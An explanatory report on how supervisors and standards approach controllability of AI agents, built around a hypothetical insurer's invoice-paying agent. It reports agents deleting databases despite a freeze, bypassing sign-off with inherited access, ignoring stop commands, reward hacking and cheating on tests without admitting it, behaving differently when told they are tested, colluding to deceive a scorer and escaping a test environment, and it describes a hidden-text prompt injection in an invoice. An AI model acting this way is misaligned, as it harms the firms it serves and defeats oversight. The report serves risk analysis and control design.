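# Controllability of AI agents that act inside organisations: what supervisors look for and how it is achieved

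## What changes when an AI system acts instead of advising

An AI agent is an AI system that plans towards a goal and acts through software tools, with limited human involvement. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers connect the model to other programs, such as an email account, a customer database or a payment system. To use one of these programs, the model writes a tool call, which is a single request to read, change, send or delete something. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes its next tool call, and the loop continues until the task is complete or something interrupts it.

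Organisations have long used AI for decision support, in which the system advises and a person acts. For example, a credit model scores an applicant and a loan officer decides whether to lend. In execution, the system itself carries out a process step, such as sending a payment. Trading algorithms have placed orders by themselves for decades, but they follow rules that somebody wrote for one narrow job. An agent takes a request in ordinary language and works out its own sequence of steps across several programs.

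Definitions of an AI agent vary in breadth. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), a terminology standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, has a very broad definition that covers anything automated that senses its surroundings, responds to them and acts to reach its goals. This arguably includes a thermostat. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, is closer to current usage. It defines agents as systems that can plan, reason and carry out goals made up of several tasks on their own.

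### From deciding to overseeing

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI agent to pay the garages, builders and law firms that work on its customers' claims. The agent reads their invoices, matches them to orders, updates supplier records and releases payments. It handles 1,000 invoices a day, averaging €4,000 and about 20 steps each, for a daily total of €4 million and 20,000 steps. If the insurer used the same model for decision support instead, the work would look quite different to the clerk in charge.

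| Part of the process | Decision support | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the invoice | The system extracts supplier, amount and account number; the clerk compares them with the document | The system extracts them and carries on |
| Matching it to an order | The system proposes an order; the clerk accepts it or looks for another | The system picks the order |
| Updating the supplier record | The system points out that the bank account differs; the clerk decides whether to change it | The system writes the new account into the record |
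| Releasing the payment | The system recommends payment; the clerk sends it | The system sends it |
| What is left for the clerk | A decision on every invoice | Setting bounds beforehand, looking at samples and alerts, stepping in when something is off |

If a clerk needs three minutes to check an invoice, checking 1,000 invoices a day takes 50 hours of work. The insurer wants the agent to act in order to save that time, so the clerk cannot go on checking every invoice. There are many arrangements in between. For example, the insurer might let the agent read and match invoices but keep payment for a person. The same model can be used in all of them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that what a person can do when an agent goes wrong also depends on the arrangement, because the organisation decides at deployment how much the agent completes between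 one point of human involvement and the next.

### How far organisations have gone

Large organisations are well ahead of small ones in scaling AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports the results of the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, published in August. In it, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

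Surveys differ on how many financial firms have deployed agents. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises a global survey in which over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage. Burges Salmon thinks most of the 21% are probably financial technology companies with products for narrow, repeatable tasks. A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents, and CIO Dive adds that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy. The gap is too wide for the two surveys to have measured the same thing.

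"Autonomy" can also mean different things here. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal or intended use without outside intervention, control or oversight, and hardly any bank can have meant that. None of these figures distinguishes an agent that drafts a payment from one that sends it.

Official figures are more limited. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise UK finance, found that 55% of AI use cases in the sector involved automated decision-making, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). Their 2026 survey asks specifically about agentic AI and took responses until 31 July, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

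### What changes in the risk

When a system only advises, its mistakes stay on the screen until somebody acts on them. In February 2023 a journalist spent two hours trying to get Microsoft's Bing chatbot to stop declaring its love for him, and he could have closed the window at any point. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes, and he learned of the deletion only after it was complete. Wang and colleagues open with these two cases and attribute the difference to how much each system was allowed to do rather than to what it was capable of.

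Their paper, from November 2026, classifies the ways interactions between people and agents fail. They searched 3,754 records in two public repositories of AI incidents, kept the 695 in which a deployed agent had failed in its dealings with people, and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, with the user involved in each contribution, and 242 as high autonomy, with the agent in the lead. All 12 kinds occurred at both levels. In these incidents, giving a system more to do mostly changed the form of the failures rather than adding new kinds. For example, an image tool went beyond a student's request by returning a headshot with lighter skin than the student's. OpenAI's Operator agent went beyond a journalist's request to find cheap eggs by buying a dozen for about $31 on his card.

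Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the size of the counts, which describe what the press reported. The high-autonomy group includes cases in which a person approved what the agent proposed, so it is wider than unattended execution. Many of the cases involve consumers or software developers, and few resemble the work of an accounts department. The incidents are good evidence that a given failure can happen and of how it unfolds, but not of how often an insurer should expect it.

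#### Errors compound across steps

The invoice agent takes about 20 steps per invoice, and an invoice is free of error only if all of them are right. Suppose that each step is right 99.5% of the time and that the steps are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of a clean invoice is then

$$0.995^{20} \approx 0.905,$$

or about 90.5%. The other 9.5% of 1,000 invoices makes about 95 flawed ones a day, with a combined value of some €380,000. The result is sensitive to the accuracy of the single step. At 99% per step there would be about 182 flawed invoices a day, and at 99.9% about 20. To get down to one a day, each step could go wrong only once in 20,000 times.

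Real errors are not independent. If the agent misreads the supplier's name early on, it will probably match the wrong order, open the wrong record and pay the wrong firm. An error rate of 0.5% over 20,000 steps gives an average of 100 wrong steps a day, however they are distributed. Those errors could affect as many as 100 invoices, if each fell on a different one, or as few as five, if every step on each flawed invoice was wrong. The figure of 95 is near the top of that range, so the true number of flawed invoices is probably lower and the typical flawed invoice probably contains more errors. Errors also cluster in time. If a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices, the agent may get several hundred wrong that week and almost none the week after.

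Not all errors are harmful. A wrong cost code is a nuisance for an accountant at the end of the month. Some mistakes are caught later, for example when a bank rejects an account number that does not exist, and an agent may notice a mismatch and go back. Clerks make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would set the agent's 95 against theirs. But the loss from a single invoice can be far higher than the €4,000 average, because a misplaced decimal point can turn €4,000 into €400,000.

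The insurer should worry most about an error that later steps build on without anyone noticing. Wang and colleagues describe such a case at Lovable, a company whose agent builds software for its users. The agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed, and the faulty check went out in more than 170 apps.

#### Errors repeat quickly, and some are permanent

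A clerk who misunderstands a new invoice format repeats the mistake every time, but slowly, and the colleague at the next desk may well read the format correctly. The agent has no such colleague and processes about two invoices a minute over an eight-hour day, so a systematic mistake that goes unnoticed for an hour affects 125 invoices worth €500,000. Software can act much faster. In one incident in the taxonomy, a coding agent running in the programming tool Cursor deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds.

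Some of the damage can be undone. The insurer can restore the old address in a supplier record if it kept a copy. It can recover a payment to the wrong account only if the recipient or a bank returns the money, and it cannot unsend an email to a customer. The same command can be harmless or destructive depending on details that the person who gave the task never saw. A user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache (its temporary files), and the agent deleted an entire section of the drive. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed.

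#### Text that the agent reads can redirect it

An agent that processes invoices routinely reads text written by outsiders. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it works on as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks where the instructions end and the documents begin. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing instructions in a document, an email or a web page so that an AI system will follow them as if its operator had written them.

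An attacker could send the insurer an ordinary-looking PDF invoice with a line of white text on a white background saying that the supplier has a new bank account and that the insurer should update the record and pay today. If the system only provides decision support, the clerk would see a recommendation to change the account and might telephone the supplier. An agent that executes tasks already has the tools to update the record and make the payment. Forged letters about new bank details fool clerks too, but a hidden line that works on one invoice will probably work on the next hundred, and the attacker can try many wordings with very little effort.

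The taxonomy includes a related theft, in which an attacker gained access to the dashboard of a trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make it move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until 55.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether, about $106,200, had left the wallet. The attacker had to get into the dashboard first, which is harder than sending an invoice.

### Controllability

Better models will reduce these errors but not eliminate them. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, notes that engineers should expect a certain error rate from machine-learning methods (ISO/IEC, 2023). This is one reason supervisors, the public authorities that oversee firms, ask about control as well as accuracy.

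Controllability is the degree to which people can limit, observe, stop and correct a system while it operates. The fullest treatment among the standards is the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Following ISO/IEC 22989, it defines controllability as the property that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, which can be simple software, such as a program that blocks every payment above €10,000.

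Under ISO/IEC TS 8200, a controllable system must be able to show its state to the controller, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions so that its state changes. For the invoice agent, the state would include which invoice it is working on, which records it has changed and which payments are waiting. The instructions would include pausing, skipping an invoice and cancelling a payment. ISO/IEC TS 8200 calls a system out of control when it is in an unsafe state and can no longer receive or execute instructions. The cause may be as simple as a broken connection. The specification also classes every uncertain state as unsafe. If nobody at the insurer can tell whether the last 50 payments went out, the agent is in an unsafe state even if all 50 were correct.

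Neither condition in TS 8200 mentions time. ISO/IEC 25059 defines a related term, intervenability, as the degree to which an operator can intervene "in a timely manner to prevent harm or hazard". This matters for agents because a stop button that takes a minute to work would meet both TS 8200 conditions, yet would have been too slow to stop a deletion that took nine seconds.

Controllability requires that people can step in when it matters, but not that they watch the system constantly. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) sets the goal that users should not need to monitor an AI system in detail or intervene repeatedly as a matter of routine. A clerk who has to follow all 20 steps of every invoice is in effect still doing the old job. The ability to step in has to exist in the software before anyone can assign the clerk the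 duty to use it. ISO/IEC accordingly describe controllability as a "technical prerequisite of human oversight".

Splitting controllability into four abilities is a convenience, and other authors divide it slightly differently. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists the abilities to direct, oversee, intervene in and override a system, but leaves out repair. Wang and colleagues ask what a person can know, see, stop and undo. Repair belongs on the list for any agent that moves money, because people will discover some errors only after the payment has gone out.

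Limiting an agent means restricting what it can do, whatever its instructions say. The freeze in the Replit case was only an instruction, and the agent ran destructive commands anyway. The surrounding systems have to enforce a limit, and the limit has to fit the task. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug in 2025, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The invoice agent needs to read bank details to pay suppliers. Before the first invoice arrives, the insurer should decide whether the agent also needs to change them.

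Observing an agent means being able to tell what it is doing, has done and will do next. A user who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. The insurer's agent takes 20,000 steps a day, too many for anyone to watch, so observing it depends on records and alerts that pick out the few steps worth checking.

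The incidents suggest that stopping an agent, which sounds like the simplest of the four, can be difficult. An agent built on OpenClaw began deleting a Gmail inbox in bulk and continued despite repeated commands to stop. Those commands reached the agent as further messages, so they depended on its cooperation, whereas cutting off its access to the mailbox would not have.

Correcting an agent means undoing what it did and preventing it from doing the same again. With Microsoft's Copilot, only the first part succeeded. A false and defamatory result about a person was removed but came back three days later. If the invoice agent has paid a fraudster's account, the insurer has to find every other payment to that account, ask the banks to return the money and restore the supplier's old details. It also has to make sure that the agent does not repeat the mistake when another invoice contains the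 same hidden line.

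## Why supervisors ask about control as well as accuracy

An accuracy figure is an average over past cases. If the insurer runs its invoice agent on 10,000 old invoices and the agent pays 9,990 of them correctly, the measured accuracy is 99.9%. The insurer can use that figure to predict how many errors to plan for on an ordinary day, but it is a poor guide to how much money the agent could lose on a bad day.

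Controls limit the loss directly, so nobody has to foresee its cause. A payment system that refuses payments above €5,000 will refuse them whether the agent misread a decimal point, a software update went wrong or a fraudster hid an instruction in an invoice.

### What an average leaves out

An average error rate counts every wrong payment equally, whether it sends €400 to the wrong garage or €400,000 to the wrong law firm. Most agent failures do seem to be small. Reward Hacking in the Wild's website *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model rated the harm as negligible or minor in about 79% of them and severe in 3.4%, or 121 complaints. Nobody verified the complaints, and people probably post about disasters more readily than about trifles, so these percentages would not carry over to an accounts department.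 But a pattern of many small losses and a few very large ones is plausible there too.

Testing has trouble detecting rare but disastrous payments. If a disastrous payment has probability $p$, the chance that $n$ test payments include none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives roughly $n = 3/p$. To be 95% confident that disasters happen less than once in 100,000 payments, the insurer would need 300,000 test payments with no disasters. The insurer takes 300 days to make that many payments, and the agent's developer may well have changed the model by then.

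Rare situations are a related difficulty. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) used a multinational company's purchasing records, covering 251,734 cases from order to payment, to examine how often staff had faced each decision before. They counted 42 kinds of situation when they described each only by the activity under way, and 668 when they added the type of item, the rule for checking the invoice against the delivery, the amount of money and whether a person or a system was acting. At that level of detail, 1.65% of decisions were of a kind that appeared fewer than 50 times in the records, and 12.5% of a kind that appeared fewer than 1,000 times.

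Overall accuracy $a$ then has two parts, where $B$ is the share of rare decisions:

$$a = (1-B)\,a_{\text{familiar}} + B\,a_{\text{rare}}$$

With $B$, the share of rare decisions, at 1.65% and accuracy on familiar decisions at 99.9%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 98.3% to 99.9%, depending on how many of the rare ones the agent gets right. If the same share applied to the insurer, about 330 of its 20,000 steps a day would be rare.

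Past records are a decent guide to familiar work. Pal and Bhattacharya built a simulated agent from the earliest 80% of cases and ran it on the latest 20%. The agent always took the step that staff had most often taken in the same situation. The frequency of that step in the earlier cases predicted the agent's accuracy on the later ones to within 3.4 percentage points on average. That margin is rather wide for an agent that moves money, since an agent that is right 99% of the time has an error rate of only 1%. The simulated agent was much simpler than a language model, and the test counted a step as correct if it matched what staff had done, even when staff had made a mistake.

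Accuracy on ordinary invoices is an even weaker guide to how an agent will handle invoices written to deceive it, because attackers look for inputs that work. The company Gray Swan tests AI models by paying members of the public to attack them. Its *Latest News* page describes a contest, published in March 2026, in which 464 people made over 272,000 prompt injection attacks on 13 leading models, and each model failed to resist at least one.

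Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on safety tests, includes a broader contest from November 2026, in which attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 230 of them for an even chance of at least one success against the most resistant model. The real number could be much higher, because an invoice leaves an attacker less room than a contest does and similar attempts tend to fail together, but sending invoices costs a fraudster almost nothing.

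An agent can also reach its goal in a way nobody wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system satisfies the measure of success without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A test that measured only free space would count this as a success. The invoice agent could similarly clear a backlog by marking disputed invoices as approved.

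Reward hacking distorts accuracy figures as well. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, examined records of past tests and found agents solving tasks with information they would not have had in real use, so their scores overstated their ability. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

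### Two agents with the same error count

Suppose that two agents each release 1,000 payments a day, averaging €4,000. Agent A makes an error in 0.1% of payments, and nobody checks them. Agent B makes an error in 1%. A reviewer, meaning an employee who approves or rejects an agent's actions, looks at each of B's payments and catches 90% of the bad ones before the money leaves. The payment system also holds each of B's payments to €5,000 and halts B after 20 rejections in a day. On an ordinary day, the number of bad payments that get through is

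$$\text{A: } 1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1 \qquad \text{B: } 1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times (1-0.9) = 1.$$

Now suppose that a software update corrupts the account number on every payment. Nothing interrupts A, which can send the day's entire €4 million to the wrong accounts. B's reviewer rejects nine payments in ten, so the twentieth rejection comes after about 22 payments, or 11 minutes at the usual pace. By then the number of bad payments that have left is, on average,

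$$20 \times \frac{1-0.9}{0.9} \approx 2.2.$$

The bad payments, at no more than €5,000 each, cost about €11,000 in total. The number varies by chance, but in 97% of such faults no more than five would go out.

Faults on this scale are rare but do happen. In 2012 faulty software cost the US trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. One such fault every 1,000 days would add an average of €4,000 a day to A's losses, as much as all of A's ordinary errors cost, and about €11 a day to B's. An insurer that watched A for a year of 250 working days would have a 78% chance of seeing no such fault, and would then underestimate A's average losses by half.

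The 90% catch rate is the weak assumption. It is invented for the example, and the insurer would have to replace it with a rate measured from its own reviewers. The next table shows the results at lower catch rates, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Bad payments the reviewer catches | Errors that get through on an ordinary day | Bad payments that leave before the halt on a fault day | Cost if each is €5,000 |
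|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 2 | €11,000 |
| 50% | 5 | 20 | €100,000 |
| 20% | 8 | 80 | €400,000 |
| 10% | 9 | 180 | €900,000 |

The catch rate on a fault day may also differ from the usual one. It could be higher, because a run of twenty wrong account numbers is hard to miss. It would be close to zero if the supplier records themselves were wrong, because each payment would match the corrupt record the reviewer checked it against. B would then never reach 20 rejections. The €5,000 limit would still hold, but 1,000 payments of up to €5,000 can add up to more than the insurer normally pays in a day. Control bounds the loss "whatever the cause" only if the bound does not rely on somebody recognising the cause, so the insurer needs a limit on a total, such as the amount that can go to recently changed accounts in one day.

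When several agents work together, rejecting a bad action may not be enough either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with an automated check and could see what their teammates had submitted. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

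These tasks rewarded agents for passing a check, which differs from work such as paying invoices. But Faisal describes similar behaviour outside an experiment. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents in the test also escaped their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An organisation whose agents share a work log should probably remove rejected actions from the log as well as block them.

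### Whether better models solve the problem

If more capable models were more dependable in every respect, control would matter less with each new release. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that greater capability does not automatically bring greater reliability, so organisations have to measure reliability separately. Drawing on fields such as safety-critical engineering, it divides reliability into four parts:

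- consistency, or whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions
- robustness, or whether it copes when conditions change
- predictability, or whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how severe the consequences are when it does fail.

Two equally accurate agents can differ in how easy they are to control if one is more consistent than the other. Suppose one agent always fails on one particular supplier out of ten, while another has a one in ten chance of failing on any invoice. If each supplier sends the same number of invoices, both agents are 90% accurate. The insurer can give the difficult supplier to a clerk and let the consistent agent handle the other nine without error. It can't do this with the erratic agent, whose errors can fall on any supplier. That agent's chance of paying any one supplier correctly eight times in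 a row is $0.9^8$, or about 43%.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, shows how far models differ in one kind of dependability. Gray Swan measured the share of runs in which agents using each of 20 models cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

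The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, which gives some support to the view that capability and good behaviour improve together. But the improvement is uneven, with rates ranging from 8.0% to 19.5% within Google's Gemini 4 generation. The ranking also changed for resistance to planted instructions, where Google's newest models were among the strongest. A buyer who chose a model for its low cheating rate would not necessarily get the one that is hardest to manipulate.

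The figures for individual models are also uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with an interval (95% or similar) from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

An AI agent may behave differently at work than it did in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt agents into taking a shortcut, and it did so in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and tried the line in only one environment. If the result holds more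 widely, a low cheating rate in a test that the model recognises as a test is weak evidence of how it will behave at work. A control such as a payment limit avoids this problem because it works the same way in a test and at work.

So far, agents seem to be bad at defeating their controls. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combine deception with overreach, meaning an action outside the task the agent was given. In five cases, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the 25 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had applied it. This is encouraging, but the catalogue includes only incidents that somebody discovered, so an agent that erased its traces would be less likely to appear in it.

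### The supervisors' own reasons

The risk chapter of the FSB's June 2026 draft has a separate passage on agents, which begins with unauthorised actions. An agent can set or change its own objectives as it learns from its surroundings, and may then do something illegal, unethical or unapproved. People may find the action difficult or impossible to override or correct.

The next risk is erroneous actions, which are closest to what an accuracy test measures, but the FSB is concerned with more than the error rate. Some errors appear only once the agent is in live use, and they can be very hard to detect in real time. The FSB suggests that firms may sometimes need a second AI system to monitor the first.

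The other risks on the list have little to do with accuracy, and an invoice agent that pays every invoice correctly could still cause most of them. An agent may expose customer data because it fails to recognise that the data is sensitive. A compromised agent can disrupt connected databases and other systems, and several agents that each work as intended may interact in ways nobody planned. As firms use more agents, staff can no longer follow the agents' decisions as they happen, so an agent may drift away from what the firm wants before anyone can step in.

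DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports a case from the FSB's final text, published on 15 October. During testing at a large life insurance company, people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they were not authorised to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Testing how accurately those agents handled ordinary requests would probably not have revealed either problem.

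Supervisors also have to look beyond the single firm. The FSB notes that many financial firms rely on the same few models, so their systems may behave alike and make market stress worse. In the two-agent example, a fault in a shared model could affect several insurers on the same morning, and each insurer's accuracy tests would have covered only its own system. Suppliers may also replace the model inside a product without adequate notice, in which case the firm's accuracy results apply to a model it no longer uses. A limit that the firm enforces in its own payment system still applies after the change.

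"Controllability" covers several separate demands, and a supervisor can make one without the others. The FSB addresses them under headings such as human oversight, cyber security and the management of outside suppliers. It also asks for accuracy testing. Its 12 voluntary practices include one on performance, in which it asks firms to assess, test and monitor each use of AI in proportion to its importance and risk. The next practice is on human oversight, which the FSB treats as an addition to accuracy testing, so a firm can't answer questions about accuracy just by pointing to its stop button.

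The FSB lists several misconceptions that undermine oversight, including the beliefs that AI systems nearly always produce correct output and that involving a person is enough to make oversight effective.

### Where control needs accuracy

Better accuracy allows tighter control, because an inaccurate agent sets off strict controls too often. B makes about 10 errors on an ordinary day and its reviewer rejects nine of them, so a halt at 20 rejections would be a false alarm only about one day in 900. If B instead produced the 95 flawed invoices a day from the earlier calculation of compounding errors, the reviewer would reject about 85 of them, and B would reach the halt after some 230 invoices, in less than two hours. Staff would soon ask for a higher threshold. At 120 rejections, false alarms would almost disappear, but about 13 bad payments would go out on a day with a fault, instead of two.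 If the same reviewer checked the far more accurate Agent A, the insurer could set the halt at six rejections, and an average of less than one bad payment would go out on such a day.

Weak controls can also be worse than none if people rely on them. Suppose the insurer replaces A with B because B is cheaper and the insurer expects a reviewer to catch 90% of the extra errors. If the reviewer is rubber-stamping (approving requests without examining them) and catches only half, five errors a day get through instead of one. On ordinary days, the insurer would have been better off with A and no reviewer. Even a conscientious reviewer has a dull job, because at three minutes per payment and an error rate of 1%, a bad payment turns up about once every five hours.

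Then there is the cost. Pal and Bhattacharya express the trade-off in a formula for the expected cost of a case, which simplifies to

$$C = c_A T + (c_H - c_A)H + \lambda E.$$

Of the $T$ decisions in the case, $H$ go to a person. Each decision costs $c_A$ if the agent makes it and $c_H$ if a person does. The agent makes $E$ errors in the decisions it handles alone, and each error costs $\lambda$ on average. Sending more decisions to people raises $H$ and lowers $E$, so extra control is worthwhile only while the errors it prevents would cost more than the added expense of using people. Because $\lambda$ is an average, the formula suits ordinary errors better than a fault that affects every payment.

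For Agent A, full review could easily cost more than it saves. The 50 hours of checking a day would cost €2,000 at €40 an hour. It would prevent 0.9 errors a day, saving €3,600 if none of the money could be recovered, but only €360 if banks returned nine-tenths of it. In that second case, the remaining €1,640 a day would be worth paying to protect against a fault that loses the whole day's €4 million only if such a fault happened more than about once in ten years.

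A cheaper control could provide most of that protection. The insurer could check a random tenth of A's payments as they go out, for €200 a day, and halt A after three rejections. If the checks catch 90% of the bad payments they cover, about 30 bad payments, worth some €120,000, would go out on a fault day. This is far more than B would lose, but it is 3% of the €4 million, and the checks cost a tenth as much as full review. Limits also make garages wait longer for their money. When the average invoice is €4,000, many correct payments would exceed a €5,000 limit and go to a clerk.

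Car makers have long had a formal way to weigh control against reliability. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (how likely the driver or others involved are to avoid the harm by reacting in time). These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are, from A to D, the strictest. At the highest severity and exposure, a hazard is rated B if almost any driver can handle it and D if many drivers cannot.

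By the same logic, an insurer that cannot stop its agent quickly should demand a much lower error rate from it. The comparison has limits, because a driver is already at the wheel when the brakes fail, while the insurer's clerk may learn of a fault only when a garage phones about an unpaid bill.

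## What supervisors and laws require

Regulators have not written an equivalent of ISO 26262 for AI agents. Most of the laws that bind firms predate agents and do not mention them, and most of the texts that discuss agents in detail are guidance that firms are not legally required to follow. The insurer has to read the guidance to learn what its supervisor will probably ask about the invoice agent, and the law to learn what the supervisor can enforce.

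### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The FSB published the final text of its 12 sound practices on 15 October 2026. They address financial institutions of every kind. They are voluntary but carry weight because the FSB's members include 71 financial authorities and central banks from 25 jurisdictions (葉, *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險*, 2026). The law firm Skadden expected even the draft to influence supervisors and advised firms to compare their own governance with it (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

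DIGIT notes that larger institutions, and those using AI in critical functions, may need more extensive safeguards than a small firm that uses AI for low-risk tasks.

The June draft already listed many controls for agents, and the final text expands on the same framework. The FSB recommended least privilege, which means giving agents and any sub-agents only the access their tasks need. It also suggested that firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval. A board could rule out some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business.

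The draft was stricter about payments. Its examples include human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, an audit trail of every agent's transactions, and no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment. An insurer that denied its invoice agent direct access would turn it back into decision support at the final step. A value threshold would take much less staff time. If 5% of the 1,000 daily invoices exceeded it, a clerk would have 50 to check, which would take two and a half hours at three minutes each.

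To help staff observe agents, the draft recommended giving each agent its own identifier and recording the important intermediate steps as well as the result. The record could include the agent's reasoning at each decision, the tools and data it used, and what it counted as success. Staff would look for access that the task does not explain. For example, if the invoice agent started opening customers' medical files, the record should show this even if every payment was correct.

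The draft also listed kill switches, which range from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover to people. It included less on correcting errors. It recommended keeping earlier versions of prompts and settings so that a firm can return to them, but this does not reverse payments the agent has already made. Customers should be able to appeal against decisions, but this helps only if they notice the error.

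In the draft, reviewers also need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and firms should investigate when a reviewer approves everything. In one of the draft's case studies, a large bank uses an agent to propose rules for detecting card fraud. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and staff approve each new rule before it takes effect. Human review is practical here because staff check each new rule rather than the millions of payments it will screen.

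#### What changed between June and October

The FSB strengthened its advice on human approval. The draft listed approval checkpoints among the steps some firms take. The final text advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The insurer would therefore have to decide beforehand which events stop the agent. Sensible triggers might be a changed bank account, a first payment to a new supplier or an unusually large amount.

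The FSB said it strengthened the advice on agents because of the responses to the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. Reuters also points to a series of incidents that had worried policymakers, including the July attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, which happened after the draft came out.

The FSB also dropped its June recommendation that firms adapt their human resources controls as they used more agents and treat the agents as "synthetic employees". In October it removed the phrase and instead told firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

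The comparison with employees fails where agents cause trouble, because an agent may not understand what a manager intends and has no job to lose. A clerk asked to clear a backlog of disputed invoices knows without being told that the manager doesn't want them all marked as approved. Training, appraisal and discipline rely on this understanding and on the employee's wish to keep the job, so a firm that used them to control an agent could easily overestimate its control.

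Comparing agents to employees is still partly useful. Firms give each employee a login, restrict what it can open and cancel it when the person leaves, and they should do the same for agents. In its response to the draft, JPMorgan Chase accepted that some ways of tracing an agent's actions resemble controls on employees. It objected to the label and wanted firms to focus on what the controls must achieve, such as showing who started, configured, approved or supervised an agent.

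葉 reports another addition, a principle called "least agency", under which an agent gets only the permissions and access its task requires. As described, this is hard to distinguish from the draft's principle of least privilege. Security specialists generally use "least agency" more broadly, to cover how much an agent may decide for itself as well as what it can access. For example, an invoice agent that must be able to make payments could still be barred from choosing when to make them.

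### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act legally binds providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them in their work. The Act has no separate category for agents. Their duties depend on what the system is used for, and the strictest duties short of a ban apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk.

In finance, the high-risk list covers assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Outside finance, it includes recruiting and managing workers, admitting students, deciding on public benefits and running critical infrastructure. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products is also high-risk.

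Paying garages and builders is not on the list, so the Act's main rules on oversight and logging do not apply to the invoice agent, even though it moves €4 million a day. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a misdirected payment to a builder does not obviously threaten any of these. Approving a health insurance claim is not on the list either when a private insurer handles it, although the FSB's draft used this as an example of a decision that might merit human approval.

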